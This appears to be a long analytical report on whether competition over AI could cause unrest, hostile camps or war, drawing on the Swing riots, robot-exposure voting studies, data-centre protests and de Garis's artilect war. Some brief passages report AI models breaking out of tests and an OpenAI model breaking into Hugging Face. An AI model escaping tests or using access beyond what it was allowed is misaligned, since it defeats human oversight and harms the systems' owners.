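Competition over AI could cause unrest if people lose their jobs faster than they can find new ones, if data centres make their towns worse places to live, or if they come to fear the technology itself. It could also cause unrest if they believe that people they cannot remove from power are making the decisions in secret. By late 2026 data centres had provoked broad opposition in the United States. Most of it was legal, but there had been a few attacks on people and buildings. The best historical evidence is about job losses, but AI had not yet caused unemployment on nearly the same scale.

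### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In August 1830 farm workers in Kent, in south-east England, began to riot against threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. The unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents, many of them arson. It became known as the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", an imaginary leader whose name rioters signed on threatening letters.

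Historians had long blamed the riots on threshing machines, a poor harvest, the loss of common land and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the effect of the machines. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, often placed by someone selling or letting a farm that had one. They added machines listed in agricultural surveys and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with at least one.

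That difference alone does not prove that the machines caused riots. Farmers might have bought more machines in places that were restless for other reasons, or avoided buying them where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and British farmers preferred to grow it on light soil because heavy clay was hard to work. A parish with light soil was more likely to get machines for a reason unrelated to how angry its workers were. Parishes entirely on light soil averaged about 0.4 riots each, and those entirely on heavy soil averaged about 0.2. In the decades before 1830, soil had made no clear difference to unrest.

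This method works only if soil affected the riots solely through the machines. Parishes with different soils had similar population densities, shares of farm workers and spending on poor relief, which supports this assumption, but wheat-growing parishes could still have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Caprettini and Voth controlled for population, location and other known differences, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots. Their estimate based on soil was 6.4 to 6.6 more riots per machine, which is probably far too high because the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of them. If the records were equally incomplete everywhere, each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, and the effect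 is closer to 0.7 riots per machine.

The machines alone were not enough to cause the riots either. Farmers had been buying them in growing numbers since about 1810 without riots on this scale, and even in 1830 about three quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no unrest.

Labourers who had other ways to make a living rioted less. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. It was also weaker where landowners had enclosed less of the common land, on which labourers had kept cows and sheep. Caprettini and Voth regard these results as suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups of parishes. Voth told the American Economic Association that a welfare system that stops people from losing too much becomes more important as technology destroys more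 jobs. England had an early welfare system in 1830, the Poor Laws, but it was under growing strain.

The threshing machine was unusually hard on workers because it took away the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most English counties and created no skilled jobs in return. More recent technologies have mostly spread gradually and displaced smaller groups, such as telephone operators. If competition leads companies to release AI that can do most of the work of several occupations within a few years, its effects would be more like those of the threshing machine than those of the automatic telephone exchange. The labourers could also move to other work, whereas an office worker who loses one job to AI may find that AI can do the next one too.

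A 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* also reported that areas with riots adopted technology and registered patents more slowly for decades afterwards. The published article does not repeat this finding, so the evidence for it is weak. If it is right, riots can slow technology down, which gives a government that wants to win a technology race another reason to fear unrest.

### Robots and votes

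The labourers of 1830 could not vote, and most of their successors could not until 1884. People who lose work to a machine today can vote against the government. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied whether they do. They estimated which occupations each person would probably have had before automation, how easily machines could do that work, and how fast the person's country was adopting robots. They could not rely on people's current jobs, because someone who had already lost a factory job to a robot would look unaffected.

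Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found that people who were more exposed to robots tended to support the radical right more, even after allowing for nativism, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. Their earlier paper, *We Were the Robots* (2019), covered 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. It estimated how fast each country would adopt robots from the pace of adoption in other countries, in case something else in the country affected both its politics and its use of robots. *We Were the Robots* also found that exposed people were less satisfied with government and democracy, and less confident that they had any political influence.

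According to PsyPost, the researchers see automation as one of many processes behind the rise of the radical right, and they suspect that anger about it moved people to the right partly because trade unions had declined. A later study of 15 countries by Anelli and co-authors supports the part of this explanation about union decline. It found that union membership fell in regions with more robots, mainly because jobs moved from industries with strong unions to industries without them.

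Voting for a radical party differs from unrest and may even replace it, because it gives angry people a legal way to be heard. Industrial robots also affect factory workers most, while AI can do much office work. Office workers may react differently, but if they too lose faith in their influence, elections will do less to calm them.

### AI and jobs in late 2026

American employment had held up by late 2026. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers normally lay off or dismiss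 each month. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend, though many of them will end when the buildings are finished.

The count of layoffs blamed on AI could be too high or too low. A company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because investors may prefer that explanation to falling sales. It can also use AI instead of replacing people who leave, which doesn't count as a layoff. That would mostly hurt people looking for their first job, and it would fit the stalled hiring, although hiring stalls for many other reasons.

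US workers' share of the economy has fallen. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the year was on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). The figure does not show how much of the fall AI caused, and pay can still rise when workers get a smaller share of a growing economy. But people can riot even when their country is not getting poorer. The threshing machine, for example, raised landowners' profits and reduced labour's share of income.

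The race between developers can speed up job losses only if other businesses adopt what the developers build. Only a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to census figures in the same Fortune article. Slow adoption gives people time to adapt, but it also makes low unemployment in 2026 a poor guide to what will happen when most businesses use models that can already finish a day's skilled work.

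### Power, water and land

Many Americans turned against data centres within a year. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites two polls by Heatmap, an energy and climate news site. In August 2025, registered voters were evenly divided over having a data centre built near them. In May 2026, 21% were in favour and 71% against.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that residents complain about data centres' noise, pollution and heavy use of electricity and water, and that so many want to speak at city meetings that some cities have moved them outdoors. In the Louisiana town where Meta is building a data centre, residents say their water has turned brown, and many now drink only bottled water, though their complaints do not establish that the construction is responsible. Higher electricity prices affect people who live much further away. AlterNet's *Red state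 residents lead growing 'rebellion' against data centers that Trump loves* quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, as saying that everyone in the rural areas concerned was already angry about the prices.

Towns often get few permanent jobs in return. Kerwin Olson, who runs an environmental coalition in Indiana, told Fortune (2025) that technology companies were asking for tax breaks and planning exemptions "to build a $3 billion box that creates maybe 30 jobs".

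The race for computing power makes these disputes worse mainly because developers are in a hurry. Fortune (2026) reports that they are moving into new areas because they can connect to power there sooner. This takes them to farming towns whose planning boards have never considered a data centre, and some of these towns have no zoning rules. A company in less of a hurry could wait for a connection somewhere more used to data centres. People would still argue about data centres without an AI race, since banks, shops and film services need them too, but towns would have more time to write rules first.

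Most opponents have used ordinary politics. In Prince William County, Virginia, disputes about data centres have led to recalls, resignations and primary defeats of elected officials. The movement includes left-leaning environmentalists and conservative farmers, and the issue is one of the few major ones that do not divide Americans by party, according to 2 News (2026). This makes the movement harder to stop but probably also less likely to turn violent, because neither party's supporters can treat it as an attack by the other. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reports that protests and other opposition put about $130 billion of American data centre investment at risk by mid-August. Opponents who can stop projects at planning meetings have little reason to destroy them.

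### Fear of the technology itself

Many Americans distrusted AI companies before the break-ins of 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55% of the AI experts in a parallel survey.

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models. The four are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits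 Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) mentions biological weapons as well as cyberattacks.

The nonprofits also say that the threat from AI has forced them to divert money and staff from other work. This matters because private groups can sue under the law on unfair business practices only if they have lost money or property themselves. California's highest court decided in 2023 that diverting resources to fight a threat can count as such a loss. Even if the nonprofits can sue, a judge may well hesitate to use this law to stop a whole industry. Whatever its chances, the lawsuit is a peaceful attempt to get a decision from a public authority.

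The complaint cites the companies' own warnings that AI could one day destroy humanity. Amodei, for example, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly". Companies often say they continue because a less careful rival would otherwise develop the technology first. They may be sincere, and the race models described earlier show how they could be right. But a frightened person who hears this explanation from every company may conclude that none of them will stop voluntarily. Most people who think so will look to courts and elections, and a few might decide that only force will work.

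### Attacks on people and buildings

Early on April 10, 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Less than an hour later, a man went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt in the attack. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas at the headquarters. The federal complaint alleges that he travelled to California to kill Altman, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026). San Francisco's district attorney also charged him with attempted murder, as Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports.

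Prosecutors allege that the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He had written about "our impending extinction", according to the complaint quoted in Daily Sabah's *Man attacking home of OpenAI boss charged with attempted murder*. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). If both accounts are right, he chose his target because he feared AI, but it is much less clear that this fear would have made him violent without the illness. Gunfire also struck Altman's home a few days later (Barr, 2026, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*), but the motive can't be inferred from the shots alone.

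In another shooting, somebody fired at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a $500 million data centre, and left a note on the doorstep that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Nobody was hurt. The FBI was investigating but had made no arrests when Moneywise reported the case.

In Montreal, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute, late on September 15, 2026. Police arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby, according to The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). She was soon released without conditions. Wilkins describes pictures from the Canadian broadcaster CBC that show the words "burn the data centers" on a wall. Mila does academic research and is not a frontier developer, so the vandals either did not distinguish between the two or did not care about the difference.

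These incidents are too few to establish a trend, but researchers who follow political violence are worried. The Miami Herald reports that the Soufan Center, a research group, has recorded a rise since early 2024 in online threats against data centres and the people who build them. A study published in April by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, found that people's grievances were shifting from company executives to local officials. Local officials are easier to find and seldom have guards.

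After the attack on Altman's home, several Silicon Valley figures accused the industry's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). After the Indianapolis shooting, a trade group called the AI Infrastructure Coalition said that opponents' "rhetoric has consequences", Heatmap reports. An extreme warning might well push an unstable person towards violence. But AI executives have issued some of the most extreme warnings, and nobody could discuss a real danger if every warning counted as incitement.

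### Decisions that people feel they cannot influence

Secrecy can turn a dispute over a data centre's water use into one about who is in charge. Residents list secret negotiations among their complaints about data centres. A company may keep its plans quiet to protect a lead, or for the other reasons described earlier. If residents hear of a project only after officials have agreed to most of it, they have good reason to think the public meeting is a formality. The federal government has also refused to publish its rules for examining new AI models, so voters cannot judge whether those rules are any good.

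Outsiders can also do little to remove some of the people in charge of AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it proposed giving a company held by its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on almost everything except the election of most of the board, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A separate trust elects those directors.

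Voters can remove local officials, as those in Prince William County discovered, and they can also change which party controls Congress. Democrats won control in November 2026, and Swenson reports that they stress the need to regulate AI. People are less likely to turn to violence when they can see that elections change something. The danger is greater if they vote against a project or policy and it goes ahead anyway, for instance because a higher level of government overrules them to stay ahead of China. There is less direct evidence that secrecy leads to unrest than that lost work does, but the European finding that exposed workers feel politically powerless suggests that secrecy and lost work could reinforce each other.

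### The charge that opponents are helping China

In May 2026 the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said that opposition to data centres was "not organic and local" and that foreign money was behind some of it. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that several wealthy technology investors have made similar claims about China, with little direct evidence. In June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee claimed there was "strong evidence" that influence campaigns linked to China were partly responsible for the opposition (Scott, 2026, *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers*).

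OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to write material against data centres. OpenAI thought that a private firm working for provincial governments in China had run them. OpenAI wants more data centres, so it has an interest in this story, but it also has usage records that nobody else can see. Chinese state media have also criticised data centres, and Masley mentions a billionaire sympathetic to the Chinese Communist Party who funds fringe American groups. Those groups have helped block projects in one or two places.

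Local complaints about bills, noise and farmland are enough to explain most of the opposition to data centres. The bot networks and organisations described above don't come close to explaining why 71% of voters would oppose one near their home. Masley calls the bot networks ineffective and most of the organisations tiny. Much of the opposition is also in conservative areas, where a left-wing fringe group has little influence. Collins (2026) points out in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* that Republicans lead 55% of the opposition.

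This accusation depends on the race more than the other grievances do. An official who thinks the country is competing with an enemy can treat an argument about a substation as a matter of national security. A farmer who complains about a well and is told that China is behind the complaint will probably trust the official less. Real foreign interference also becomes harder to expose if officials have already blamed it for ordinary opposition.

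### Reasons to expect little unrest

The strongest reason to doubt that AI will cause serious unrest is that most people still have jobs and most opponents still use legal means. They have sued companies, voted out officials and filled planning meetings, which suggests that the political system is working. The few attacks have not led to copycat attacks on the scale of 1830, when rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in under five months.

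Earlier fears about automation also passed. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission on technology and automation, partly because many people expected machines to cause mass unemployment. Unemployment averaged 5.2% that year and had fallen to 3.8% by 1966, when the commission reported. Caprettini and Voth accept that unrest over technological unemployment has been rare, but warn that it might not stay rare. Colantone is fairly hopeful about robots. He told Bocconi University that the firms that adopt them tend to succeed, producing wealth that governments could use to help the people and regions that lose out.

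Colantone's argument depends on governments spending the money that way. A government that fears driving AI companies abroad may be reluctant to tax them, and one that is spending heavily on a race has less left for welfare. The record of past scares is encouraging but not conclusive, because machines have never before been able to do so many kinds of work at once.

Unrest could still break out after several quiet years. English farmers used threshing machines for decades before the Swing riots, which followed a bad harvest. If AI follows the same pattern, unrest would be most likely in a recession, when companies replace workers they had kept on and displaced workers cannot easily move to another industry. Unemployment benefits and help with moving or retraining would then matter more than the exact number of jobs lost to AI.

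### Repression in the name of the race

A government can also make unrest worse by how it responds to peaceful opposition. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that police had arrested at least 37 people at protests against data centres during 2026, and that most had been peaceful and had broken only petty rules. One was an Oklahoma farmer who spoke at a meeting for a few seconds longer than allowed. The officials may have wanted only to keep order, and there is no public evidence that they acted because of competition with China, but their reasons may make little difference to the people arrested.

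Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, describe threats against local officials as well as arrests of residents. A councillor who expects to be shot at cannot represent anybody properly, so police have to investigate such threats. But they go wrong when they treat opposition itself as a sign of danger. An opinion column in The Blaze quotes a Philadelphia police bulletin obtained by the Intercept. In it, police warned that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking AI data centres, but admitted that the authorities had no specific information about any plan to do so in the area.

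House Republicans' appeal to the FBI connects surveillance to the race more directly. Investigators could properly look into secret payments from a foreign government. But if they start by assuming that China is behind local opposition, they could end up examining the finances and messages of thousands of people who merely dislike a building. AI would make that easier, since a model can read far more messages than a police department can. Anthropic warned that AI could do the work of a large security service for authoritarian governments. The warning also applies to an elected government that fears its critics.

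Repression can stop riots without removing their cause. In England, army units put down the Swing riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the labourers' winter work did not come back. Two years later Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which gave more men the vote but left out the labourers. Research cited by Caprettini and Voth links the reform to the riots. A government that believes it must not fall behind a rival may be even less willing to make concessions, because many of the protesters want to slow the technology.

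## Could people divide into hostile camps over AI and enhancement?

Since about 1990, several writers have predicted that people will fight over whether to create beings superior to themselves, either intelligent machines or genetically altered humans. By December 2026 people disagreed strongly about AI, but they had not formed two stable camps. People who agreed on how fast to build it often disagreed about who should be in charge afterwards.

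### Why Hugo de Garis expected a war

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who worked on artificial brains, raised the idea in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). He developed it in *The Artilect War* (2001), a manuscript he published as a book in 2005. "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is his word for a machine of godlike intelligence. He predicted that a dispute over whether to build artilects would lead to a war late in the 21st century that would kill billions.

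De Garis's argument begins with his expectation that computers would store one bit of information on each atom by about 2020. In a 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, he calculated that a hand-held machine of this kind could flip 10⁴⁰ bits a second, compared with about 10¹⁶ for a human brain. Computers had not come close by 2020. The ratio would be a poor measure of intelligence anyway, as de Garis partly accepted when he wrote that builders would also have to learn how brains work. But the war he describes requires only machines that people believe could overpower them, and many people at AI companies in 2026 thought such machines were close.

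De Garis also thought that nobody would stop voluntarily. Companies would earn too much from intelligent robots, and neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry would risk letting the other get ahead. This premise now looks more plausible than his physics, although it is still doubtful that China is racing to superintelligence.

He also thought builders could not prove that an artilect was safe. He expected them to evolve artilects by trial and error, which would produce circuits too complex for anyone to predict their behavior. Testing would be dangerous too, because a machine might suddenly become uncontrollable during the test. Developers build today's models differently but cannot fully predict them either, and several models broke out of tests in 2026.

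People would then divide according to what they valued most. The "Cosmists" would want to build artilects as a kind of religion and think one artilect worth a trillion trillion human beings. The "Terrans" would accept no risk of human extinction and would consider killing a few million Cosmists justified to save billions of other people.

De Garis saw no room for compromise because humanity must either build artilects or not. The Cosmists could not end the conflict by moving to a distant asteroid, since their artilects could come back. People also could not avoid it by adding computers to their own brains. That would work only if everyone changed at the same rate, and a Terran would see the result as an artilect in disguise, all the more frightening because it looked human. The Terrans would also have to attack before artilects became too strong to defeat, and the Cosmists would know this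 and arm themselves.

De Garis expected the Cosmists, who want to build extremely intelligent machines, to hide because they would lose the political argument. After some disaster, perhaps a household robot poisoning its owners, frightened voters would force governments to ban machines above a certain level of intelligence. Committed Cosmists would lose their university jobs, and governments would spy on them at home. Some would move to countries without a ban. A few hundred others would form a secret society, perhaps after secretly testing recruits with truth drugs, and pose as asteroid miners or a religious order. They would develop weapons in case the Terrans, who oppose building such machines, found them. He Jiankui, who edited the genes of twins, also hid his work because the rules prohibited it, although the only threat he faced was from regulators.

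The weakest part of de Garis's argument is his claim that compromise is impossible. People can choose how capable to make AI, how quickly, and under whose control, and in his own scenario governments set a limit before the Cosmists break it. The scenario depends on a group that will accept nothing less than godlike AI and can build it in secret. In 2026 a frontier model still required huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but secrecy would become easier if the necessary computing power became much cheaper.

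His predicted death toll is also weakly supported. He drew a rising line through the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars and extended it to the end of the 21st century. More powerful weapons can make a war deadlier, but they do not make it more likely, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

### Genetic classes

The molecular biologist Lee Silver described a slower division in *Remaking Eden* (1997), in which parents who can afford it buy genetic advantages for their children, much as they now pay for early education. He imagined the United States in 2350, where the "GenRich", a tenth of the population, run business, science and the media, and the "Naturals" do low-paid work. Eventually members of the two classes can no longer have children together.

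The classes in this forecast could become separate species only if almost nobody had children with a member of the other class for many generations, because the children of mixed couples would usually carry some of the altered genes.

In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) feared that altering humans into a new species would lead to genocide. The altered humans might see ordinary people as savages, fit to enslave or kill, and ordinary people might kill the altered humans first to prevent this. Annas had already told the World Conference against Racism that neither group was likely to treat the other as equals, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Remembering George Annas (1945-2025)*. He and his colleagues proposed a treaty under which every member state would outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically altered embryo. Their reasoning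 is close to de Garis's because fear leads to a preventive war in both scenarios.

In *Transhumanism*, Francis Fukuyama (2004) criticised the movement of that name, which wants to use technology to raise human abilities, because he worried about its effect on equal rights. He argued that liberal democracies give everyone equal rights because they assume a shared human essence that matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. People who had altered that essence might claim greater rights than those left behind. He also asked whether anyone could hold back once some had moved ahead, which is the same pressure to keep up that drives an arms race. He expected people in the poorest countries to be unable to follow.

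### Would equal rights survive?

Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, replied that democracies have only ever assumed that people are equal under the law, not that they are equal in ability. Someone with a better memory or a longer life could still make moral choices, and would have the same claim to rights as anyone else. In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan argued that enhanced people would have no greater claim, because everyone who meets the threshold for personhood has full moral status and there is no higher rank to reach.

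Agar (2012) disagreed in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, arguing that beings with a higher moral status than persons are possible and that it would be wrong to create them. If they existed, it might be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for their benefit, as many people now think it permissible to sacrifice animals in medical research.

Even if Buchanan is right, equal moral status does not guarantee equal rights. Children have full moral status but cannot vote, and a society run by much cleverer people might decide that ordinary adults were not competent to vote either. People can also ignore a sound argument for equality. As Fukuyama pointed out, the American Declaration of Independence called all men equal in 1776, when women and black people did not have equal rights. Many more people have full rights today, as Bostrom notes, but some gained them only after a great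 deal of violence.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argues against the prediction of genocide between enhanced and unenhanced people. It notes that modern societies already include people of very different abilities, and that their laws and institutions stop the strong from killing or enslaving the weak. For example, the tallest 90% of the population don't kill the shortest 10%, although they could if they worked together. Bostrom also expected a continuous range of enhanced and unenhanced people, with no clear line between two species.

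Height is a reassuring example because nobody organises politics around it. In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists organised the killing of Tutsi who spoke the same language and mostly shared their religion, and the killers used identity cards to tell who was Tutsi. A biological gap is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for genocide. It matters more whether leaders turn a difference into a political division and control the means of violence. Bostrom also made an exception for beings so capable that a few of them could take over the planet, and gave superintelligent machines as the most likely example.

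If more people had access to enhancement, leaders would have less of a division to exploit. In IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, the transhumanist James Hughes compares enhancement to literacy and laptops, which societies have tried to spread rather than forbid. The comparison works well for drugs and devices but less well for embryo editing, because adults can still learn to read, while it is too late to edit them as embryos. Making embryo editing free would narrow the gap between rich and poor children but create one between children and their parents.

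### What surveys find

De Garis used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction. He expected about 10% to say yes, but usually 40% to 60% did. He took this as a sign of a bitter conflict to come. However, people who attend a talk on artificial brains are not typical, and the yes-or-no vote made them look like two camps even though he noticed that most were as torn as he was. He described himself as publicly a Terran and privately a Cosmist.

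Broader surveys are more lopsided. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute chose the questions, and the 64% combines people who would wait with people who would never agree. The institute's open letter of the same month calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people had signed, including religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. Their signatures don't show whether they would ever accept superintelligence, though a strict Terran would reject the letter's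 conditions because they allow for building it one day.

Opinion on enhancement depends heavily on the technology. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults from November 2021, 56% thought brain chips for faster thinking would be bad for society and 13% thought they would be good. Opinion was evenly split on editing babies' genes to reduce their risk of serious disease, with 30% in favour, 30% against and 39% unsure. Hardly anyone has seen these products, so opinions could change quickly.

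Concern about AI also crosses party lines in the United States. Pew found in 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. The gap between experts and the public is much wider. In Pew's surveys from April that year, 56% of AI experts expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of all adults. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, but only 16% of South Koreans were.

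### Builders who want to be able to slow down

In July 2026, many staff of AI companies, who should be the core of the Cosmist camp if de Garis was right, signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the list on July 28, when it had 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter of them (267) anonymous. Some of these AI builders were apparently hiding their doubts, perhaps from their employers. This is a different kind of secrecy from the one de Garis predicted, in which builders would hide their work from the public.

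The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They disagreed among themselves too. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed to sign.

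Companies and their employees also took different positions. Days earlier, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had backed a letter that presented open-weight models as the path to safety, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Some people changed their minds. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Altman as a leading supporter of faster AI development, but after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, he said it might be necessary to pace development. Leaders who change their positions after accidents like this are less likely to end up in a war over principle.

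### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued publicly over whether people should ever let superintelligent AI decide for them. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to it. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that machines are safer drivers. An old Anthropic slide that emerged in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which sounds very like the views of de Garis's Cosmists.

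Mills also collected earlier remarks in which Amodei said that people would want to hand some life-critical decisions to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. The second remark is an arms-race argument, because a country would give up control to keep up with a rival, whether or not the machine had better judgement.

Alexandr Wang, now Meta's head of AI, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he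 did not address his previous remarks. Amodei also accused rival chief executives of dealing in slogans, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

This quarrel was partly commercial, since Anthropic had the leading model and its rivals would benefit if the public thought Anthropic wanted to give up human control. Mills's account of opinion inside the company also relies on unnamed sources. But the underlying disagreement is real, because an AI system could be safer than people at a task and still leave them with less say over their own lives.

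The quarrel fits de Garis's two camps badly. Everyone involved was building very powerful AI, so none of them was a Terran. Amodei had signed the statement on slowing down in July, yet in November critics accused him of wanting to surrender to the machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, where people worry most about the technology. Wang defended human control while leading Meta's attempt to build superintelligence.

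Politicians could simplify the dispute into a partisan one. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible Democratic candidate for president, argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and not to robots. Religious principles are hard to bargain over, and if one party adopted this one and the other rejected it, voters might begin to choose their views on AI by party. There is little sign of that so far, and a conservative Republican could easily have made the same argument.

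### When does disagreement become organised violence?

A moral dispute can last for decades and concern life and death without causing a war. Many American opponents of abortion believe it kills hundreds of thousands of children a year. The National Abortion Federation, which represents clinics, counted 11 murders, 42 bombings and 200 arsons between 1977 and 2022. Individuals and small groups carried out these attacks, while most people on both sides relied on courts, elections and protests.

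The American dispute over slavery led to a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. The two sides mostly lived in different states, whose governments could raise armies, and slaveholders stood to lose much wealth. After Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860, many Southern leaders also concluded that they would keep losing if they stayed in the Union.

In 2026 the argument over AI looked much more like the argument over abortion than the war de Garis predicted. Supporters and opponents lived in the same towns and sometimes worked for the same companies, and neither side had an army. Opponents could still win elections, lawsuits and planning disputes. De Garis expected arson and attacks on company heads before the war. A few people had attacked AI executives and offices, but there was no public evidence that any organisation had directed them. Enhancement had not yet produced an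 enhanced class for anyone to fear.

The belief that time is running out is the condition closest to being met. Someone who thinks superintelligence is only a few years away and will probably kill everyone has the same reason as a Terran to strike first. Nearly all the people who have publicly expressed this view have responded with books, open letters and lobbying, but a small number who turned to violence could do serious damage.

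De Garis expected the war late in this century, so its absence in 2026 does not refute him. He also thought machines were unlikely to suddenly surpass human intelligence within about 50 years, which would give both camps decades to organise. If the machines did improve suddenly, he wrote, the whole debate would become irrelevant. Rapid progress in AI therefore makes the war he predicted less likely, though it does not reduce the danger from the machines.

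The danger would be greater if governments took sides. De Garis imagined countries that had banned artilects imposing an embargo on those that had not. Concern about AI already varies more between countries than between the two American parties. A government that had banned superintelligence and believed a rival was secretly building it would have the Terrans' reason to attack and the armed forces to do it.

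## Could the race lead to war?

A race for advanced AI could lead to war if one government expects a rival to gain a lasting advantage and thinks it can still prevent this by force. In the past, disputes between states in an arms race became wars two to three times as often as other disputes, though most disputes during arms races did not. Nuclear weapons make a deliberate war between the United States and China over AI unlikely, but they do much less to prevent sabotage or a crisis in which each side fears what the other's AI can do.

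### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tested whether arms races made serious disputes between major powers more likely to become wars. He fitted curves to each power's military spending to measure how fast it was changing, and used the results to decide which disputes had followed an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that had followed one, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

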